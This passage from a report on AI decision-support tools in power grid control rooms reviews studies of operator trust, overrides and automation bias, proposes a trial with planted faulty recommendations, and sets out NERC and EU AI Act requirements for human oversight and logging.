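He often disregarded the recommendations, for practical reasons. ACAT identified places on the grid by bus number, while operators know them by substation name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. He said that interpreting ACAT's output took longer than solving the problem without it. The tool also too often recommended cutting off customers, which operators do only as a last resort, and it never suggested switching a line or starting an idle plant. He resolved every scenario without cutting anyone off.

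Many of these rejections were probably right, but the number is unknown because the researchers studied how he responded to ACAT and did not score each recommendation as sound or faulty. They also did not report a count of overrides. Even a complete count would not have separated justified rejections of needless load shedding from any good advice he ignored.

His trust ratings fell quickly. After the first scenario with ACAT, he rated its reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as those of the written procedures. After the second, he rated them well below. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures. (The shorter paper says five of six scenarios, but mentions two exceptions, which would make seven.) His lowest rating for understandability, 1.86, was for the statement that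 he understood how ACAT would help him with his decisions. He rated the ease of following what it did at 2.43. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making a tool more transparent may not be enough to build trust and that its performance may have to improve too. For readable modes, the more direct lesson is that labels have to use the names that operators use.

Two of the study's findings are also reasons for caution about relying on questionnaires. On the workload questionnaire, he reported little difference between working with and without ACAT. But in four of the six scenarios with enough data, his heartbeat became more regular when he used the tool, which usually indicates a higher mental load. In one of those four, this appeared on only some of the measures. He also gave his own performance the highest possible rating every time, including in runs that left limits violated.

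In one of those runs, he made an error that an override count would miss. While working on the voltage-collapse scenario in the west with ACAT available, he found a plan in the simulator's study mode that removed every violation. When he carried it out on the simulated real grid, he skipped switching a reactor because he was confident that the other steps would be enough. The violations that remained were larger than in his run without ACAT. A trial should therefore compare the plan an operator tested with the actions the operator then took, whoever proposed the plan.

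These results come from one participant, so they cannot be generalised to operators. He told the researchers that he had not used ACAT enough to judge its reliability, and he was new to the grid and its procedures. Because he alternated between runs with and without ACAT, its effect is hard to separate from his growing experience. Wenskovitch and colleagues planned a larger study with several engineers.

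### Newer trials in Europe

Some of what a better trial needs now exists. AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, and its partners include TenneT and the French TSO RTE. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), a paper from the project, treats GridOptions as one of its cases and notes that such a tool still needs measures of uncertainty, robustness and reliability before people can place adequate trust in it.

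CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, on the European Commission's site for research results, summarizes the project's progress up to September 2025. By then the project had defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios, written software that simulates cyberattacks and failures, and developed protocols for assessing operators' workload, trust and experience. Researchers could use the simulated failures to produce seeded faults of the kind described above, by corrupting the data behind a recommendation and recording whether operators noticed. The summary contains no results from operators. A February presentation, AI4REALNET (2026), lists testing with people among the project's reasons for releasing the software openly, which would allow other TSOs to repeat a trial with their own staff.

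Control room staff and engineers also report trials at meetings of CIGRE, an international power systems association. CIGRE's *C2 2026 Special Report* (2026) counts 84 accepted papers on system operation for that year's Paris session. One of the three themes covers decision support, AI and training for control room staff.

### Overrides of conventional dispatch software

Operators were overruling software long before learned tools existed. Market operators use conventional optimisation, with no trained model, to decide which plants should produce more or less, and their staff can adjust the result. Records of these adjustments cover far more decisions than any user study.

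In Great Britain, the system operator accepts offers from plants and batteries to raise or lower their output. It skips a unit when it takes a more expensive offer instead, and the skip rate is the share of energy affected. The rate depends heavily on which offers count as available. Suppose the control room needs 100 MW and takes it all from gas plants, although batteries had offered 60 MW for less. The skip rate is 60%. If 40 MW of those batteries were behind a transmission line that was already full and could not have helped, a definition that excludes them gives 20% for the same decision. The operator may also have good reason to skip a battery that would run out too soon or that it is holding in reserve. A weaker reason is that instructing many small units takes longer than instructing one large plant.

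In California, operators at the market operator CAISO can raise or lower the demand forecast before the software uses it. They can also send instructions to individual plants outside the market calculation. At PJM, which runs the grid and market in a large part of the eastern United States, the software solves several cases with different assumptions about demand, and a dispatcher approves one. In both places, an operator can change the outcome by changing an input. The software's answer is then accepted unchanged, so a log of only rejected answers would show no override. The same could happen with a learned tool if operators corrected its input forecast before running it.

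Such records are only indirect evidence about tools that recommend operating modes. They can show how often people intervene and what reasons they give, but seldom whether the intervention was right. An operator may skip a battery because of a rule, a missing data link or a sound judgement about reserves, none of which depends on how well the operator understood a recommendation. Operators have also had years to learn where conventional software goes wrong, but a newly trained model may fail in ways they have not seen before.

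Neither user study measured the override rate of a learned tool in a live transmission control room. ACAT ran in a replica, and GridOptions is in a real control room but uses no trained model. A TSO that introduced a learned tool could measure the rate from the first day by logging each recommendation, any change to the inputs, the action that followed and the operator's reason. The log would show when reliance rises or falls, but the TSO would still need to seed faults in its training simulator to measure how many the operators miss.

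## Whether readable models help people catch errors

None of the studies of grid operators compared how many faulty recommendations operators missed with and without a readable mode. Researchers in other fields have made similar comparisons by giving people the same advice in readable and unreadable forms and recording what happens when the advice is wrong.

### Apartment prices and a visible formula

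*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood using a linear formula. The researchers randomly varied whether the formula used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether people saw its coefficients (a clear model) or only its output (a black box). The clear two-feature version showed that each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

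In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised estimating the prices of ten apartments, learning the true prices afterwards, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because its formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

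People who saw the clear two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions. But on typical apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although following it would have made them more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people with a clear formula stayed closer to the model's wrong price than people with a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to a tenth, gave the same results.

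People in the first experiment also reported slightly more confidence (0.25 points on a five-point scale) in the clear two-feature formula than in the eight-feature black box, but they relied on both equally. In the second experiment, confidence did not differ significantly.

The third and fourth experiments help explain the missed errors. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model. They then corrected the model's mistakes about equally well whether it was a clear formula or a black box. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the clear formula again corrected less of the error than people with the black box. With the warning, both groups corrected more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

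Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible coefficients probably distracted people from the odd apartment. They also considered whether people who could reproduce the formula's price were sticking to the overly high number they had just entered. This may have contributed to the effect in the first two experiments, but the effect remained in the fourth, which left out the guessing step.

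This result applies more directly to readable rules than to mode names. Coefficients or a path of 18 tests through a decision tree add detail to the screen, whereas a mode name such as "the northern corridor is full" can replace detail. Grid operators also know far more about their grid than most people know about apartment prices, so they may notice an odd reading despite the extra text, though the experiments don't show that they would.

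The researchers themselves could see from the clear formula that it gave too much weight to bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment that it would value incorrectly. An engineer who studies a decision tree for a week before approving it may therefore find errors that an operator with the same tree on the screen would miss.

### When people with AI beat the better of the two

A person who catches a tool's errors and otherwise follows it should do better than the tool alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested how often this happens by combining 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

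People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an operator does with a list of modes, the second effect was g = −0.27.

The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

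If so, experienced operators should be good at overruling a tool on the kinds of congestion they handle every week. They may do worse with plans they could not have found themselves, such as ToOp's paired substation splits.

Explanations made no significant difference to the results, which counts against the claim that readable modes improve oversight. However, most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when an explanation meant the answer was likely to be right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical study was a single session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

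In studies with explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). In studies with both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it rests on 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues can't rule out that those with feedback differed in other ways. Grid operators seldom get feedback on an unsafe plan in live operation, but a training simulator could provide it.

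An update by the original team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, from 171 comparisons). Unlike in the original analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is weaker evidence that explanations help people catch errors than it appears, because people can gain by following good advice more often without catching any more bad advice. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so the update has little bearing on tools such as a decision tree for a power grid.

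### Explanations of wrong alerts

Results averaged over all advice can hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) deliberately included errors and measured how people responded. Their 57 participants had experience with AI but were not trained operators. Each judged the same 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, and the software's verdict was wrong on six of them. One group saw only the verdict, a second also had a dashboard showing which measurements had led to it, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence. Participants judged each alert once before using the interface and once after.

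| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Right decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a right first decision when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time, so the explanations brought people to about that level or slightly above it. The averages also give a rough count of faults caught, if participants could only accept or reject each verdict. On average, participants in the dashboard group rejected 2.8 of 20 verdicts (14%) and were right 14.8 times, 0.8 more than someone who accepted everything. They must therefore have caught 1.8 of the 6 faults and needlessly rejected 1.0 of the 14 sound verdicts. By the same calculation, the group without explanations caught 1.8 faults and needlessly rejected 3.4 sound verdicts, while the chatbot group caught 1.2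 faults and needlessly rejected 1.0 sound verdicts.

By this measure, the dashboard improved decisions only by reducing needless rejections. About 70% of the faults got through with or without it, and 80% got through with the chatbot. A TSO that looked only at the share of correct decisions would have concluded that both kinds of explanation improved oversight.

Other experiments of this kind have had mixed results. In the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, measures meant to improve people's reliance on software helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 tested novices.

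### Air traffic controllers and familiar solutions

Air traffic controllers are a closer match for grid operators, since they are trained professionals who monitor a physical system and act under time pressure. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, the controller turns one of them or changes its altitude. Researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for how closely a tool's advice follows the controller's own way of solving such conflicts. A mode that grid operators already use has a similar appeal, since it also fits how they work.

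Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, gave 16 professional controllers advice that sometimes matched their own strategies. The matching advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers accepted it more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. But they still rejected 61 of 256 replays (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. One possible reason is that controllers do not always solve the same conflict the same way. In a later test, *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), nine trainees also accepted matching advice more often, but the effect was not statistically significant.

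The MAHALO project then varied conformance and transparency together. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom were included in the analysis. Those in Italy had an average of about 21 years of experience, and those in Sweden about 17. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, then weeks later responded to advice in 18 short runs. The advice matched the controller's own preferences, matched those of the group, or came from an optimiser that ignored both. The screen showed the advised heading alone, the heading with a diagram of the headings and speeds that would avoid the other aircraft, or the heading with both the diagram and a written reason.

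Conformance affected how often controllers accepted advice and how much they agreed with it. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, report that transparency had no such general effect. When controllers could see how far apart the tool wanted to keep the aircraft, they responded more positively the closer that distance was to the one they preferred. Cocchioni and colleagues warn that more transparency can therefore lower acceptance, and they advise against building tools that merely imitate the controller.

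They also conclude that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system does the right thing. That is reasonable for acceptance, but a controller who has to catch errors does not know in advance whether the system is doing the right thing. The project compared kinds of advice and did not plant faulty advice, so its acceptance rates don't measure missed errors. A familiar mode would probably make grid operators more willing to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was right. More encouragingly, experienced controllers used the extra information to compare the advice with their own standard. A mode that names the full line lets a grid operator make a similar comparison.

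### A simulated chemical plant

Chemical plant control rooms resemble TSO control rooms in their alarms and written procedures. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 different alarms. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. After an hour of training, each had an hour to deal with three equipment failures, such as a stuck nitrogen valve.

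The study had four groups. The first had unsorted alarms and paper procedures, and the second had alarms ranked by priority. The third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had AI suggestions as well. The researchers measured workload with questionnaires, but this paper reports their observations and does not compare the groups' scores. It therefore gives no basis for saying that the AI reduced errors or workload.

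The observations show how people can fail to benefit from readable advice. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had no time to read them. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Some skipped crucial steps while using it and failed to solve the problem. By contrast, the group without ranked alarms reacted more slowly than the other groups and sometimes started with the wrong procedure.

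Working operators know their procedures better than students with an hour of training, so they would probably make fewer of these errors. They might also be quicker to abandon a tool that seems to contradict the procedures. Amazu and colleagues make a good case for checking that a tool's wording matches the existing documents. If the TSO's procedures use the term "loss of margin on the northern corridor", operators may mistake a mode named "northern corridor full" for a different diagnosis.

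### How a mode name could help or mislead

An operator who reads a familiar mode name may at once recall what should accompany it, and so notice sooner when the name does not fit. The studies of fire commanders and grid operators make this plausible, and the MAHALO controllers made a comparison of this kind. The faster responses in the 2013 experiment are weaker support, because the controllers were responding to their own solutions rather than detecting errors. The apartment experiment shows that people correct a model when a warning directs them to the mismatch. But that warning described the unusual input, whereas a wrong mode name describes a situation that does not exist.

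A familiar name may also make operators more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. The chatbot experiment is the most direct evidence, since its participants gave up most of their correct first decisions when the software was wrong. However, they had no professional knowledge of drone attacks, and grid operators will know more about their own lines. The air traffic controllers were professionals, but the advice they received was sound. They still rejected nearly a quarter of their own solutions, which suggests that familiarity alone does not make experts accept everything.

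Long-term use could also weaken attention and skill. Operators who read the mode from a screen every day may stop working it out for themselves, and then lack practice when the tool fails. Most of the experiments above lasted one session, so they provide little evidence about this. Wang and Baiocchi provide a way to measure loss of skill but do not report that it has occurred. The concern is reasonable for grid operators because the emergencies that would require the skill are rare.

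There is some evidence that people can learn from a simple readable model. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price an apartment before showing them the model's prediction. People who had seen the clear two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave prices closer to that prediction, probably because they had learned the coefficients. Operators might likewise learn when a transmission corridor reaches capacity and be able to say so without the tool. They would also learn the tool's mistakes, just as someone who learned the apartment formula might wrongly believe that a third bathroom adds $350,000 to the price.

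### An experiment with and without modes

To isolate the effect of showing modes, researchers should give every operator in a trial the same recommendations, with the same plant outputs, switching steps, simulated flows and list of completed checks. One group would see only this information, a second would also see the mode's name, a third the rule that selected the mode, and a fourth both. Researchers would randomly assign each operator to a single group, because someone who learned the names in one session would still know them in the next.

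The planted faults should include several types, because the arguments for and against modes predict different results for each:

- The name contradicts another display. The tool reports that the northern corridor is full, while the meters show it at 60% of its limit. If names speed up recognition, operators who see them should miss fewer of these faults.
- The name is plausible but the plan is unsafe. The corridor is nearly full, but the tool uses an old line limit, and a note from the previous shift gives the new one. If names discourage checking, operators who see them should miss more of these.
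- The rule depends on a bad input, such as a district meter that the shift log lists as faulty. Only the groups that see the rule can tell that the choice of mode depended on that meter.

Suppose operators miss 40% of faults when they aren't shown names, and the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25% when they are. By the usual formula, this takes about 152 judgements of faulty recommendations with names and 152 without. If each operator judges eight faults, the trial needs 38 operators. But judgements by the same person tend to be alike, and a correlation of 0.1 between them multiplies the number of operators needed by 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 65. If one in ten recommendations is faulty, each operator would have to judge 80 recommendations, which takes about 13 hours at ten minutes per recommendation. Comparing the fault types separately would need more operators.

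All groups should first practise with feedback, to avoid the weakness that Berger and colleagues found. The practice should contain few obvious tool errors, because early mistakes can make people distrust software for the rest of a session. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put their unusual apartments last for this reason. In a grid trial, it would be better to scatter the faults randomly among the later cases, so that fatigue doesn't affect only the faulty ones.

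A fifth group should see the plain plan and an automatic warning whenever measured and predicted flows disagree. In the apartment experiment, a one-line warning improved error correction more than a visible formula did. If the warning helps operators catch as many faults as the mode does, a TSO could improve oversight without naming any modes.

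## Who may overrule the tool and what the rules require

In both North America and the European Union, the law makes the company that runs the grid responsible for keeping it secure, whether or not the company uses a learned tool. The law also requires the company to put qualified people in the control room. The EU's AI Act adds duties for some tools, but those duties may not apply to a tool that only recommends operating modes.

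### Authority in the control room

In North America, the binding rules are the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Standard TOP-001 requires the TSO to keep its area reliable, either by acting itself or by issuing operating instructions. Plant owners and others who receive an instruction must follow it unless that is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from the personnel who run the grid in real time, and says that a discussion of options is not a command. Nobody is therefore required to follow a tool's recommendation until a person issues it as an operating instruction.

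The TSO's operators must also follow instructions from a reliability coordinator, who oversees a wider area. Another standard, PER-003, requires the people in real-time positions to hold a NERC certificate. TOP-001 also requires an assessment of the grid's condition, including possible outages, at least every 30 minutes, whether or not a new tool is working. Operators must have the authority to approve planned outages of the company's monitoring and assessment systems, so the IT department can't switch them off for an update without the operators' approval.

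The EU guideline on transmission system operation defines the five system states and makes each transmission system operator (TSO) responsible for dealing with violated limits on its grid. The TSO must prepare and activate remedial actions, and assess them with any other TSO they affect. Only certified people may work unsupervised in the control room in real time.

Both sets of rules put most of these duties on the company. The company's own procedures largely determine who on shift may order redispatch, or reject a tool's plan without asking a manager.

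### When the AI Act treats a grid tool as high-risk

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which under Annex III include safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a component is high-risk only if its user is a company that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The guidelines will not be binding even once adopted, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

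The tool must also be an AI system, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as recommendations. A trained classifier probably qualifies. GridOptions is a less certain case because it has no trained model.

The harder question is what counts as a safety component. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would injure people or damage property. Tools that only support, inform, organise or optimise do not qualify. A tool that finds the cheapest generator outputs optimises costs, so it would probably not be high-risk. A tool that recommends how to relieve an overloaded line is harder to classify, because an overload can damage the line. The European Commission also wants assessors to consider whether a backup system would prevent the damage, and a line's relay usually would. But relays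 can protect the lines without preventing a blackout, as happened in 2006, when millions of households lost power.

An online service desk run by the European Commission gives examples for electricity:

| What the tool does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
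| Warns the control centre of an impending outage, so that operators can switch loads | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |

The first two descriptions are nearly the same, and none of the examples recommends remedial actions. The reasoning about outage warnings is that the tool only adds to the operator's options and that a false warning creates no outage. This does not apply to a tool that recommends switching. If it wrongly recommends coupling two busbars and operators do so, the recommendation can help cause an outage.

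The draft's list of safety functions also seems narrower than the Act's. As adopted in 2024, the Act's definition of a safety component covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, even if protecting them is not its function. An advisory-mode tool that leaves all existing protection in place probably falls outside the high-risk category under the draft, but a TSO would be unwise to treat that as settled.

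The European Commission states that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III, so leaving the decision to an operator is not enough to avoid the category. A provider, usually the developer, can claim an exemption for some tasks, including narrow procedural tasks and preparatory tasks. Converting files or removing duplicates could qualify, but scoring or ranking the inputs to a decision probably would not. Producing a specific recommendation does not count as preparatory work. Splitting the tool doesn't avoid the rules either, because a classifier, a simulator and a ranking screen that together shape the decision count as one system under the draft.

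Classification depends on the intended purpose as the provider describes it in manuals, sales material and technical documents. A disclaimer does not change the classification if the rest of the material promotes the high-risk use. According to the European Commission, a TSO can also take on the provider's duties by changing the tool's purpose. For example, a TSO might buy a tool to estimate next week's redispatch costs and later use it to protect equipment during live faults. If that new use is high-risk, the TSO has to meet the provider's obligations. A TSO that builds a tool for its own control room, as TenneT did, has the duties of both provider and deployer from the start.

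The high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new date is fixed regardless of whether technical standards are ready. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

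A high-risk tool already in service on that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly or if public authorities use it. Tools used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The rule on design changes matters for mode tools because their builders have to update them when the grid changes. Adding three modes after a new line opens may not be a significant design change, but replacing a decision tree with a neural network could be. State-owned TSOs will also need to find out whether they count as public authorities.

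### What the Act requires of human oversight

The AI Act does not require an interpretable model, even for a high-risk system. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
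- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for instance with the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure.

Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Because this requirement concerns the output, a neural network could comply if operators knew its limits, saw the flows its plan would produce and could reject the plan. Even a readable decision tree could fail to comply if nobody told operators that it was trained only on days with every line in service. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions does not apply to the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III.

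Of the three meanings of "interpretable", checkable consequences is the closest to what Article 14 requires. A familiar mode name helps operators interpret the output, but it may increase automation bias, as explanations seemed to do in the drone-alert experiment. A provider should therefore test whether operators catch faulty recommendations, not just whether they find the screen clear.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and the Commission's draft leaves many grid tools out. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026), a position paper from the French TSO RTE, goes further than the law in stating that the Act mandates human oversight for critical infrastructure. That is still a sensible basis for designing a tool. NERC's standards and the EU guideline still apply to the TSO when Article 14 does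 not.

For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically so that its operation can be traced and risks identified. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months. Article 12 does not specifically require a grid tool to record the name of the mode or the operator's reason for an override. The six-month minimum is also short for a seasonal problem, since the record of a January override could be deleted before engineers review the modes for the following winter.

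### What an assessor would check

An assessor can turn these rules into a practical inspection, which would also be useful for a tool outside the high-risk category.

The procedures should state who on each shift may accept or reject a recommendation, and who takes over if that person is busy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* includes a regulatory officer who checks the final decision against set standards. If that officer can block an order, the procedures need to state that too. When an overload is minutes away, the check would have to be automatic or happen afterwards.

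Operators need enough time to check a recommendation before deciding whether to reject it. Suppose a line will exceed its limit at 18:00, redispatch takes 20 minutes to work and an operator needs 10 minutes to check the plan. If the recommendation appears at 17:40, the operator is allowed to reject it but has no time to check it. The tool has to show it by 17:30, or earlier if the operator may need to work out another plan. The framework also describes a proposal by Marot and colleagues for an assistant that sends an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its own action. The assessor should measure how much time is left when recommendations appear in real use, including on the busiest evenings.

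Operators need ways to find a plan without the tool, such as conventional optimal power flow and written procedures, and practice in using them. A simulator session with the tool switched off would test whether they can manage without it. The session should simulate a difficult evening, because a quiet one would prove little. These alternatives may fail at the same time as the tool if they depend on the same faulty data feed.

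**A record that someone can reconstruct.** The log should contain:

- the mode and plan shown, with any alternatives
- the version of the mode list, and the measurements and limits used
- the checks completed and those skipped
- the time of display, the time of the decision and the order actually given
- the operator's reason for an override or a changed input.

The mode's name alone is not enough, because it doesn't show how much power the tool called for from each plant. In the two-plant grid, "the line is full, so B covers the rest" applies at any demand from 100 to 160 MW, whether the tool called for 5 MW or 55 MW from B. Picault and Goubet's software, which lets a language model run grid simulations, can export a script of the analysis for auditing. A mode tool could save its calculation in the same way, together with the grid data.

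**Review after incidents and grid changes.** A new line, a changed relay setting or a different substation layout can make a mode obsolete or change what its name implies. Someone must have the power to withdraw a mode until engineers have checked it again. After an incident, the company should save the version of the tool that was running before anyone retrains the tool. For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents and to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later investigation.

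### Responsibility without the means to judge

An operator can meet every formal requirement and still have no real control. Suppose a tool issues a recommendation every five minutes and a proper check takes eight. Even an operator who did nothing else could check only 7 of the 12 recommendations issued in an hour, but the log would still show 12 approvals by a certified person. If an unchecked recommendation then overloaded a line, the company could cite the operator's approval, even though it had chosen to issue recommendations too often for the operator to check them all.

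The operator may also lack the necessary information. Someone else chose the training data, entered the line limits and decided which checks to leave out. Nobody in the control room can judge the effect of an old relay setting if no screen shows it. The investigation should then start with whoever maintained the limit and whoever designed the display.

Operators should still have some responsibility for plans that come from software. Koster found that TenneT's operators checked forecasts against other systems because they were responsible for the result, so removing that responsibility might also remove their reason to check. A fair division would hold operators responsible for faults they had the time, information and training to detect. The company would be responsible for the rest, even if it later recovered some of the cost from a supplier.

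Poorly designed records can discourage overrides. If operators have to write a reason whenever they reject a plan but can accept one with a click, accepting becomes the easy choice at the end of a long shift. It may also feel safer, because an operator who accepts a bad plan can blame the tool but has to defend a personal judgement after overriding a sound one. The TSO could reduce this pressure by also asking for a short reason for a random sample of acceptances, and by not criticising operators for a high override rate alone.

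### What a record of modes can settle

Sorting the records by mode can reveal patterns that are hard to find in columns of generator outputs. Suppose operators reject "northern corridor full" in 60 of 500 cases (12%) and all other modes together in 40 of 2,000 (2%). Engineers then have good reason to inspect that mode first. If operators cite the same meter in many of the 60 rejections, engineers can start by checking that meter. If the operators' reasons vary, the mode may be too broad or its name may be unclear.

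After an incident, engineers can check the log to see which mode was on the screen, whether it was on the approved list for that grid layout, and whether the operator ordered something else. They can also rerun the rejected plan on the saved data to see whether it would have stayed within limits. They should then repeat the run with corrected data, in case a limit or measurement was wrong.

The log cannot show whether the operator understood the mode. An operator who accepted a recommendation after four minutes may have spent that time checking it carefully or talking on the telephone about something else, and a reason typed afterwards may leave out what the operator overlooked. Interviewing the operator and replaying the same screens in a simulator would help, though an operator who knows the outcome will read those screens differently.
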